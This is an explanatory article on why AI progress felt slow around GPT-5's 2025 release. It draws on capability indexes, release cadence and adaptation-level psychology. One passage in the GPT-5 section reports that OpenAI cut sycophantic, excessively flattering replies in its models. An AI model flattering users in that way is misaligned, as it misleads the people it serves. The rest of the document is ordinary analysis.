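# Shifting baselines and the perceived pace of AI progress under frequent model releases

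## Frequent model releases and the idea of a shifting baseline

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with the thing people are judging, so they underestimate how much that thing has changed. The term comes from fisheries science. The idea offers one explanation for why many people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, report that progress has stalled even though the models' measured capability keeps rising at a steady rate.

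The best-known case is GPT-5, which many commentators took as a sign of a slowdown when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, uses test scores to compile an index of model capability. On that index, GPT-5 is almost exactly on the linear trend of 14 points a year that the best models have followed since September 2024.

The felt rate of AI progress has diverged from the measured rate. The felt rate is how fast people say or show that AI is improving, based on their own experience. The measured rate is the yearly change in a stated measure of capability. The gap could mean that people's impression is wrong, or that the measure misses something users care about. A shifting baseline explains only the first kind of gap.

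### Benchmarks, the capabilities index and the time horizon

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is saturated once models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, are both saturated. OpenAI's o3 reached 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini reached 99% on HumanEval. When Epoch AI tried to compare GPT-3 directly with GPT-5, it found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score had saturated before GPT-5 came out.

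The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score per model. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, so that a model of capability $C$ has an expected score of

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ is how sharply scores climb around that difficulty. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand; they come out of the overlapping results of many models. The formula also shows what saturation does. An improvement that lifts a model from 50% to 73% on a test pitched at its level would lift it only from 98.2% to 99.3% on a test it has nearly mastered.

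Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point difference should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale. The index shares the faults of the tests it combines, such as that a developer can train a model to do well on them. Old scores also change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new data.

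The second measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task, not how long the model runs. In the METR results that Epoch AI has collected, which come from an older version of the task suite, GPT-3 has a time horizon of about nine seconds, GPT-4 a little over five minutes, and GPT-5 about two and a quarter hours. The uncertainty is large, and the interval for GPT-5 runs from 67 minutes to four and a half hours.

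### From rare releases to weekly ones

GPT-3 dates from 28 May 2020, GPT-4 from 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 from 7 August 2025, so the gap between OpenAI's numbered generations shrank only slightly, from just under 34 months to just under 29. Releases between generations became more frequent. OpenAI improved on GPT-3 with InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 in early 2022, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 Epoch AI lists more than twenty OpenAI models and dated re-releases, and a great many more from other developers.

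Nine of these intermediate models (those released between two major version numbers) ranked first on the index at some point. The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain on previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 |
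| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 |

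GPT-5 scores almost 24 points higher than GPT-4. Someone who switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025 would have seen the whole gain at once, while someone who had always used the best available model would have seen only about a tenth of it at that point. Earlier models had already delivered the rest, and o1-mini and o1 alone accounted for more than half of the total. Time horizons show the same pattern. GPT-5's is about 25 times as long as GPT-4's but only one and a half times as long as o3's.

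GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days. The next longest leads, according to Epoch AI, were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took over, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's article on the finding, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, adds that the steps have become faster but smaller.

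Some of those changes at the top were by small margins. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new leader, and Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead by a third of a point, although the uncertainty on either score spans several points. According to Epoch AI, counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several tenures. Refitting the index can also reorder close rivals. In the data behind the tenure finding, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but in the September data Claude Fable 5 is ahead. The figure of 17 is therefore less certain than it looks, though the contrast between one year and a couple of months still holds.

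Not every release sets a record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July 2026 and fell just short of Claude Fable 5, which still led in mid-August, nine weeks after its launch. Releases are therefore much more frequent than changes of leader, and counts of them depend on which models are considered major. A chart that circulated on X in September 2026 put the average gap between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic at 73 days in 2023 and 18 in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from a Hindi daily, counts 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, or roughly one a week. That November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagships within ten days of one another, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

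A release can shift a person's standard only if the person uses it. Some people adopt new models quickly. Vercel, a cloud company that gives developers access to many models through one gateway, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and then falls by half in about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). But Vercel's customers are software teams, which can switch models with little effort. The figures don't cover casual chatbot users, who may well skip several models at a time.

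### Why developers release so often

Competition is the obvious cause of frequent releases. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A company at the frontier therefore cannot rely for long on a fixed level of capability. It has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

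Competition explains why companies would want to release models more often, but not how they became able to. Developers build a language model in two stages. The first, pre-training on a vast body of text, is long and expensive. The second, post-training, shapes the model for use, and developers can repeat it on the same pre-trained base. In autumn 2024, post-training began to yield large gains of its own through reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering.

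The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, less than four weeks later. R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the index. By Epoch AI's estimates, its additional training took about a fifth of the computation used for pre-training.

Post-training also lets developers revise a model repeatedly without changing its name. Epoch AI lists three dated versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three of Gemini 2.5 Pro from the spring of 2025. Developers seldom disclose what they changed, and a revision isn't always an improvement. The second Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about a point and a half below the first, though the difference was within the margin of error. 新智元 suggests that frequent releases have a further cause, which is that AI now helps to build its successors. It cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude could lead 26% of the company's AI research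 in August 2026. That estimate is self-reported, and it doesn't show how much less frequent releases would have been without AI's help.

### Pauly's fisheries

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, introduced the idea of a shifting baseline in a 1995 paper on how fisheries scientists decide what catch a fish stock can sustain. He argued that each generation of scientists measures change from the stocks that existed when they began their careers. Overfishing has reduced the stocks by the time the next generation starts work, so the newcomers treat the reduced level as normal and overlook the earlier loss, even if their observations are correct. A 2009 study cited in Axios' *"Shifting baselines" are changing what normal means* found the same pattern in hunters' views of their prey in Gabon and in perceptions of bird numbers in Britain.

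People's standards fall in the case of fisheries but rise in the case of AI. *Shifting baselines* (Jackson, Alexander and Sala, 2011), a book on the past and future of ocean fishing, presents the phenomenon as one of lowered expectations. Axios also applies the concept to rising standards, using the example of public safety. New York's 437 murders in 2020 seemed an alarming spike, up 40% from the year before, although the same number would have been a decline as recently as 2011. In both directions people underestimate the total change, which makes them complacent about losses when standards fall and unimpressed by gains when standards rise.

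The other, more important difference is that Pauly's young scientists had never seen the old stocks, whereas a person who found GPT-5 disappointing in 2025 had quite possibly used GPT-4 two years earlier. Ignorance of the past cannot explain the reaction of someone who had used GPT-4, so the evidence from fisheries does not apply here even though the term is the same. The explanation has to come from how people compare and remember. There are signs that baselines can move this fast. Researchers who studied reactions on Twitter to unusually hot or cold days found that people's idea of normal weather was based on the previous two to eight years. But tweets show what people think is worth remarking on, which is not quite the same as what they remember.

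### Reference point, adaptation and normalization

A reference point is the level of quality against which a person judges what they now receive. It can also be set officially. The "normal" temperature in an American weather report is a thirty-year average that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration updates every decade. When the period changed from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020, the normal temperature rose in nearly every part of the country, so the same day's temperature was cooler relative to normal than it would have been under the old average.

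Adaptation is the movement of the reference point towards recent experience. In people it happens gradually and without their noticing, and psychologists have several models of how it works. Here, a baseline shifts when a person adapts to something while it is changing and then misjudges how much it has changed overall.

Normalization is a change in what people find unremarkable, whether or not the effects of the thing have changed. When American deaths from COVID-19 reached 100,000 in May 2020, the New York Times filled its front page with a list of victims, according to Axios. The count passed 350,000 about seven months later and drew far less notice. The environmental writer George Monbiot gives a slower example in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*. He says that sheep have stripped British uplands of almost all other life, and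 that the public regards the result as natural. In his words, you "normalize whatever surrounds you".

A programmer might have worked with GPT-4 in 2023, moved to o3 in the spring of 2025 and tried GPT-5 that August. By then her reference point would have shifted from GPT-4's level to roughly o3's, and this shift is adaptation. If she had also stopped finding it odd that a machine could write working code from a sentence of English, that would be normalization. She could have completely normalized the technology and still accurately described how far it had come since 2023.

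She would also have been right to call GPT-5 a small step compared with o3. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that progress had slowed, because the size of a step depends on the time between releases as well as the rate of progress. At 14 points a year, each step is about two points if a new leader comes out every seven weeks, but 34 points if nothing is released for 29 months.

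## The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, presented it as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI would match or exceed human intelligence. Within days, commentators were citing the model as evidence that progress had slowed or stopped.

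GPT-5 is a group of models. A fast model answers most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them for each request. Customers on the $200-a-month plan also got GPT-5 Pro, which reasons for longer. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew the older models, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, which users had previously picked from a menu. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*, OpenAI's technical documentation pairs each new model with the one it replaces, with the fast model succeeding GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking succeeding o3. How much better GPT-5 seemed to users therefore depended partly on which model they had been using.

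Much of the improvement that OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 was in reliability and cost. The company reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and that with reasoning they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. It also reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Even if OpenAI's figures are right, such gains are hard to notice in a single conversation, because users don't see the errors a model avoids.

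### Reactions in the press

The press was mostly unimpressed. Five days after the launch, Futurism collected verdicts from other outlets, including Axios's judgment that the model had "landed with a thud". The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw et al., 2025) reported that people widely saw GPT-5 as an incremental improvement, not the big step they associated with a new GPT number. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the newspaper that people had expected to discover something totally new. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the moment to the start of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when investors abandoned the field because its systems weren't making money.

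The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), by the computer scientist Cal Newport, described GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had stalled. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher, quoted in TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025), said more mildly that language models had entered their "Samsung Galaxy era", in which each new one is slightly better than the last.

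People who follow AI models closely tended to be calmer. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged GPT-5 a solid step on the existing trend but nothing like a step change. The forecaster Wildeford reached much the same view in *GPT-5*, calling the model "very on-trend" and disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. GPT-5 also took first place in every category on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Wildeford gives this result little weight because he thinks typical voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one. But it suggests that the hostile reception had little to do with the quality of GPT-5's ordinary answers.

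The quotations that the press chose made opinion look more uniform than it was. The Financial Times first printed only half of a comment by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, which made it seem that he thought AGI had become a distraction. After he complained, the newspaper added his next sentence, which said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly".

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

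In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist Garrison Lovely answered the critics by pointing out that people compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, ChatGPT was less than four months old and ran on GPT-3.5, which was already nearly a year behind OpenAI's best work. The last numbered generation, GPT-3, dated from 2020.

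GPT-5 made large gains over GPT-4 itself. It scored almost 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Lovely cites a different composite of leading benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. At least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4 on that composite by then. GPT-5 could also take in 400,000 tokens at once, compared with GPT-4's 33,000, and cost less than a tenth as much to run.

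GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on a subset of 477 problems. The choice of problems and the way evaluators run the test affect the score, but not by enough to explain the rise from 2.8%.

Epoch AI calculates from METR's older results that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Lovely concedes that the smaller second multiple suggests a relative slowdown. But OpenAI took just under 29 months to achieve it, compared with 33 and a half months for the first. The time horizon therefore doubled at about the same rate in both periods, every 6.5 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

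Even the smaller jump, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is uncertain. GPT-5's margin of error alone allows any multiple from about 12 to 50. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, which uses a revised set of tasks, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's fell by the full amount and GPT-4's did not change, the multiple would be about 49. Because revising the tasks can double the multiple, the difference between 36 and 25 is weak evidence of a slowdown.

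Early ChatGPT users never saw the whole jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They moved from GPT-3.5, whose time horizon METR put at 36 seconds, to GPT-4, at a little over five minutes. That ninefold increase astonished people, though the multiple from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about three times as large.

Epoch AI also compared the generations on ordinary benchmarks and found dramatic gains both times. To capture "perceived progress", it chose tests that the AI community cited widely in each period and that the older model struggled with, which left each newer model plenty of room to improve. Because the two sets of tests are different, the comparison can't establish which gain was larger.

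The starting point poses a smaller problem. Epoch AI could not find the original GPT-4's scores on three of the tests, so it used later versions and treated the resulting gains as loose lower bounds. For two of the three, it used the June 2023 version, which its own index now places four points below the original. The margins of error overlap, but the gains on those two tests may be overstated. The same caution applies to an often-repeated remark by Peter Gostev, who went back to the June 2023 version after GPT-5's launch and struggled to find any interesting task that it could do.

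### GPT-5 compared with the models just before it

GPT-5 was a small improvement over its immediate predecessors. The table compares it with five earlier OpenAI models, using the scores and dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| GPT-5 compared with | Released | ECI gain | Days between releases | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 23.8 | 877 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21.2 | 451 | 17.2 |
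| o1 | December 2024 | 7.3 | 233 | 11.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.9 | 113 | 9.5 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2.5 | 58 | 15.7 |

The gain shrinks almost tenfold from the first row to the last, but the gain per year has no such downward trend. GPT-5 came 58 days after o3-pro. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 58 days would produce a gain of only 2.2 points.

The short comparisons are too imprecise to measure a rate. A one-point error in o3-pro's score would change the last figure in the table by more than six points a year, and the upper end of o3-pro's margin of error is above GPT-5's score. These comparisons therefore rule out very little, and they cannot rule out a modest slowdown.

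The ten steps from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's averaged 2.4 points, or 1.4 without the two largest, o1-mini and o1. GPT-5's step was the third largest, so it was an above-average release by the standard of the previous two and a half years.

*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) quotes a researcher who says that scientists always make minor changes and call the result a major release once enough of them have accumulated. Before GPT-4, the changes had mostly accumulated out of public view. By the time GPT-5 came out, OpenAI and its competitors had already released most of the changes one at a time.

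Early announcements may also have reduced the surprise. OpenAI demonstrated o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, and according to Wildeford the results were well beyond what people had expected. If the demonstrated version was as good as the released one, someone who followed AI news closely saw a gain of only 2.9 points between the demonstration and GPT-5's release seven and a half months later, a rate of less than five points a year. Their impression of a slowdown accurately reflected what they had been shown, though it came largely from how early o3 was demonstrated.

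Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Many of them would have known GPT-4o much better than o3, and GPT-5 scored about 21 points higher than GPT-4o. They may have gained much less than that in practice, because GPT-5's score of 150 is for the model at a high level of reasoning effort, and the router sent most questions to the fast model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5*, on his blog TheZvi, that people underestimated the release because they judged the default system when they should have judged GPT-5 Thinking. His argument is fair as a point about what AI could do in August 2025, but less fair as a criticism of users, who were judging what OpenAI had given them.

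### The case for a real slowdown

Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Lovely asked which benchmarks he meant, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval. The MMLU score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

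Lovely replied that both tests were saturated. GPT-4 had left only 14 points to gain on MMLU, so no later model could have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain. HumanEval also looks different if one counts failures, which fell from 33% to 6.6%, a fivefold reduction. The reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't show that progress continued, because a saturated test can neither reveal a slowdown nor rule one out.

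Newport has a stronger argument, because he proposes a cause. A 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers had described how language models improve as developers make them larger. In an interview carried by NSPR (2025), an American public radio station, Newport said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell right on the curve the paper predicted, and that progress then became a lot flatter. In a blog post with the same title as his article, he explains that companies found larger pre-training runs were bringing diminishing returns, so they turned to post-training, which he says improves a model at specific kinds of task without the broad leaps of earlier years.

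The old method of improving models by making them larger had weakened before GPT-5 came out. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was much larger than GPT-4, and Understanding AI describes it as the model that everyone had expected OpenAI to call GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 5 points below o1, which was already two months old. Among models without reasoning, Epoch AI finds a gain of only 6 points a year. But reasoning models more than made up the difference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

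The index is a poor measure of whether the newer gains are narrower. Wildeford explains that benchmarks work best on well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks, so models improve most in the areas that are easiest to measure. Users whose work is less clearly defined could therefore be right to report little change. Wildeford cites Daniel Litt, a mathematician who noticed no real improvement in his field, and Jesse Richardson, an election forecaster who didn't find GPT-5 good at forecasting. These were first impressions from a few days' use, but both men had a record of testing models in areas they knew well.

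The slowdown may also have been real in casual conversation. Altman told reporters in the week after the launch that the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate" but that chatbots were "not going to get much better". TheZvi takes him to mean that ordinary chat has little room left for improvement. If so, someone who asks for a recipe or a polite email would be right to find each new model much like the last, and would be wrong only in assuming the same of programming or mathematics.

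Understanding AI raised a more specific worry, that there had been no big jump in the six months before GPT-5 and that reasoning models might also be reaching diminishing returns. It was right about the lack of a big jump. After o1, no step exceeded 2.5 points, and the gain from o1 to GPT-5 was equivalent to 11.5 points a year, slightly below trend. However, the margin of error on o1's score is wide enough that the rate could have been 14 points a year, and later results are evidence against a plateau. In June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year.

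Wildeford's description of GPT-5 as "on-trend" is supported by a forecast he had made in advance. He predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, somewhat below his central estimate but well inside the range. He did count GPT-5 as evidence against one view. After the demonstration of o3, some people had thought that developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly and cause a sudden acceleration in 2025. He argues that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been well above the trend, which it was not. People who expected that acceleration had good reason to be disappointed by a model that only kept to the trend.

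### Which complaints frequent releases can explain

Frequent releases, each a smaller step than before, best explain the complaint that GPT-5 felt incremental. The Information, quoted in Futurism, remarked that there had been so many releases since GPT-4o that "the improvements can feel incremental". Lambert wrote that progress had felt slower for a while for the same reason. If this is the main explanation, people who had skipped the intermediate models should have been the most impressed. Lambert expected this, predicting disappointment on Twitter and satisfaction among 99% of ChatGPT's users. Neither he nor the other commentators had survey data to check this.

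Release cadence explains less about the expectations attached to the name GPT-5. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 could each do something that earlier models could not, and Understanding AI considers disappointment with their successor inevitable. OpenAI added to the anticipation, and Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* just before the launch. Promises and past successes can set a reference point just as recent experience can, and some of the promises were of AGI. Cadence did contribute indirectly, because the intermediate releases left no single large improvement to carry the new name. Wildeford and Understanding AI both think OpenAI should have given the name to o1. The capabilities available in August 2025 would have been the same, but the name would have marked one of the biggest improvements in the series.

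Another complaint, that GPT-5 was hardly better than its rivals, was largely accurate. In Epoch AI's independent tests, it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and it failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues at Princeton found that it was cheap and fast but mid-tier in performance across a range of tasks. GPT-4, by contrast, had led the field for almost a year. But a narrow lead is evidence about OpenAI's position among its competitors rather than the pace of AI progress, because several companies can reach similar performance while all of them are improving quickly.

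Some of the poor reception came from faults in the launch and the product rather than from people's standards of comparison. Lambert noted mislabelled charts and faulty demonstrations at the launch event. The router malfunctioned on the first day, according to CTech, and some users suspected that it was sending their questions to cheaper models than the ones they were used to. Anyone who got a weaker model than before was right to think the product had become worse.

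The removal of GPT-4o drew the angriest reaction. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some people had lost a way of working they relied on, and others something closer to a companion. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for the model's return. On the Sunday after the launch, Altman promised to bring it back and admitted that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake. Paying subscribers had access again by Tuesday.

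A rising baseline would make people indifferent to a better model, but it would not explain why these users asked for the old one back. They were judging warmth and familiarity, which capability benchmarks largely do not measure and which OpenAI had deliberately changed. The company reported that it had cut sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them, and acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied.

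CTech took the return of GPT-4o as a sign of how little OpenAI had gained since GPT-4. It described GPT-4o as more than two years old, which was true of GPT-4, but GPT-4o had been out for only fifteen months.

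## How the standard of comparison rises with experience

Frequent releases can explain the disappointment with GPT-5 only if people's standard of comparison had risen within a few months. Since the 1930s, when Harry Helson began to develop adaptation-level theory, psychologists have studied how such standards change. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how the theory spread from colour vision, which Helson first wanted to explain, to behavioural psychology and eventually economics. Helson set out the full theory in his 1964 book, *Adaptation-Level Theory*.

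### Adaptation level and the hedonic treadmill

A person's adaptation level is the level at which a stimulus feels neutral. When someone lifts boxes, for example, those above that level feel heavy and those below it feel light. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that Helson calculated the adaptation level as a weighted geometric mean of all the stimuli a person has encountered so far. Lifting a series of heavy boxes therefore raises the level, and a box that once felt heavy can start to feel light.

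Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended the theory to happiness in 1971. They proposed that anything better than a person's adaptation level gives pleasure but also raises the level, so the pleasure fades. Staying happy would take an endless supply of improvements, which they compared to a treadmill. They also thought that people measure themselves against others, and that this comparison is especially powerful. For example, a pay rise is less welcome to someone whose colleagues still earn more.

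If the treadmill worked perfectly, no change in circumstances would have a lasting effect on happiness. Consistent with this, a well-known 1978 study found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than a control group, but it included only 22 winners and 22 controls, too few to detect a modest difference, and nobody had measured their happiness beforehand. In the same study, 29 people left paraplegic by accidents were clearly less happy than the controls.

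Studies that follow the same people for years show that how quickly people adapt depends on the event. Luhmann and Intelisano's review draws on several such studies, including a German survey that has recorded life satisfaction every year since 1984. On average, people get used to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years, and more slowly to the death of a spouse. The effects of unemployment and disability last longer. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) proposed five revisions to treadmill theory, the first of which concerns the assumption that people return to a neutral state.

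These studies are about satisfaction with life rather than opinions of products, but they give reason to doubt that people's standards always catch up with their circumstances.

### Steady progress with a rising reference point

A simple rule describes how a reference point could follow experience. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, apply it to income, and it works equally well for the quality of a language model. Let $x$ be the quality of the model a person uses and $r$ her reference point. Each month the reference point moves by a fraction $a$ of the gap between them:

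$$r_{t+1} = r_t + a\,(x_t - r_t)$$

With $a = 1$, she compares each month's quality only with the month before. With $a = 0$, her reference point never moves. (Luhmann and Intelisano describe $a = 0$ as a comparison with the average of all past experience, but the formula doesn't have that property.)

Now suppose that quality rises by $g$ every month. The gap $d = x - r$ then changes according to

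$$d_{t+1} = (1-a)\,d_t + g$$

Each month, adaptation shrinks the gap $d$ by $a\,d$ and progress widens it by $g$, so the gap stays constant when $d = g/a$. From any other starting value, the gap moves towards $g/a$, covering a fraction $a$ of the remaining distance each month.

Epoch AI's estimate of about 15 index points a year since April 2024 gives $g = 1.25$. Nobody has measured $a$ for users of AI, so any value is an assumption. With $a = 0.25$, the gap settles at 5 points, so the reference point trails current quality by four months of progress.

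The gap stays at 5 points as long as progress continues at that rate. Someone who adapts in this way should feel that AI is improving at a constant pace, because her reference point rises but never catches up. Baucells and Sarin reach the same conclusion about income in an example set in Japan. Consumption rises by one unit a year, from 10 to 50, and satisfaction stays the same because the reference point rises at the same rate.

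She should also notice when progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, the gap would have settled at 2.7 points, so the later rate should have felt nearly twice as fast.

Release cadence changes the timing of these gaps. If a new model comes out every $n$ months and delivers all the progress since the last one, the gap on release day is

$$P_n = \frac{n\,g}{1-(1-a)^n}$$

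With $a = 0.25$, this peak is 5.7 points for a release every 2 months and 36.3 points for a release every 29 months, the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When releases are frequent, the user's gap alternates between 5.7 and 4.3 points. The gap for a user who waits 29 months is much larger at first, but it falls below one point after just over a year and stays there for the last 16 months of the wait.

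The average gap over time is $g/a$, or 5 points, whatever the cadence. After a release, the monthly gaps are $P_n$, $(1-a)P_n$, $(1-a)^2P_n$ and so on, and they add up to $n\,g/a$ over $n$ months.

This kind of adaptation cannot by itself make steady progress feel like stagnation. It could if people judged progress by their excitement on release days, because that excitement peaks less than a sixth as high when releases are frequent. It could also mislead newcomers. Someone who starts with a gap of 20 points would see it shrink to less than 8 within six months and might conclude that AI had slowed down, when only her standard had changed.

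The same rule gives a rough idea of how GPT-5 would have seemed to different users. Suppose someone always used the top model on Epoch AI's index, and each month her reference point moved a quarter of the way toward that model's score. By August 2025 her reference point would have been about 145, roughly 5 points below GPT-5's score of 150. The gap would have been about 9 points when o1 came out and 7 when o3 did. For someone who had used only GPT-4o since its release, the gap at GPT-5's launch would have been 21 points.

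### How much depends on the assumptions

The gaps depend heavily on the assumed speed of adaptation. Baucells and Sarin cite an estimate that people's standards absorb at least 40% of a rise in income, most plausibly within the first year. With a monthly $a$ of about 0.042, standards would absorb 40% in a year. The table shows the gaps, in index points, for that value and three others.

| Fraction closed each month | Average gap | Peak, release every 2 months | Peak, release every 29 months |
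|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 50.9 |
| 0.10 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 38.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 36.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 36.3 |

If people adapted to AI as slowly as in the first row, frequent releases would affect the peaks much less, and every new model would still seem far above the standard. Adaptation can explain the muted reception of GPT-5 only if its speed is nearer the bottom of the table. Using a single speed for everyone is also a simplification. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that the term "hedonic adaptation" covers a range of processes, some of which involve judgment, background assumptions and ways of coping.

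Incomplete adaptation would make the feeling of stagnation even harder to explain. If a user's reference point only ever rose by 40% of each gain, the other 60% would accumulate as a gap between the model's performance and her reference point. After the climb of almost 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, that gap would be about 16 points and still growing, so steady progress would impress her more and more.

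The choice of scale also affects how fast progress feels. The index rises roughly in a straight line, but METR's time horizon grows exponentially. If a person's reference point followed the horizon in minutes, the gap in minutes would keep growing, and steady doubling would feel faster every month. Baucells and Sarin use logarithms for income that grows by a constant percentage, which also fits Helson's geometric mean. On a logarithmic scale, with a doubling every 6.2 months and $a = 0.25$, the current time horizon would always be about 1.6 times the reference point.

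People may also compare a model with its rivals. Baucells and Sarin include social comparison by making the reference point a weighted average of a person's own past and the level of her peers. If a user gave equal weight to her past experience and to the best competing model, and that competitor was as good as the model she uses, the gap between her model and her reference point would fall from 5 points to 2.5. Close rivals could have made GPT-5 seem less impressive than GPT-4 even if the pace of progress had not changed.

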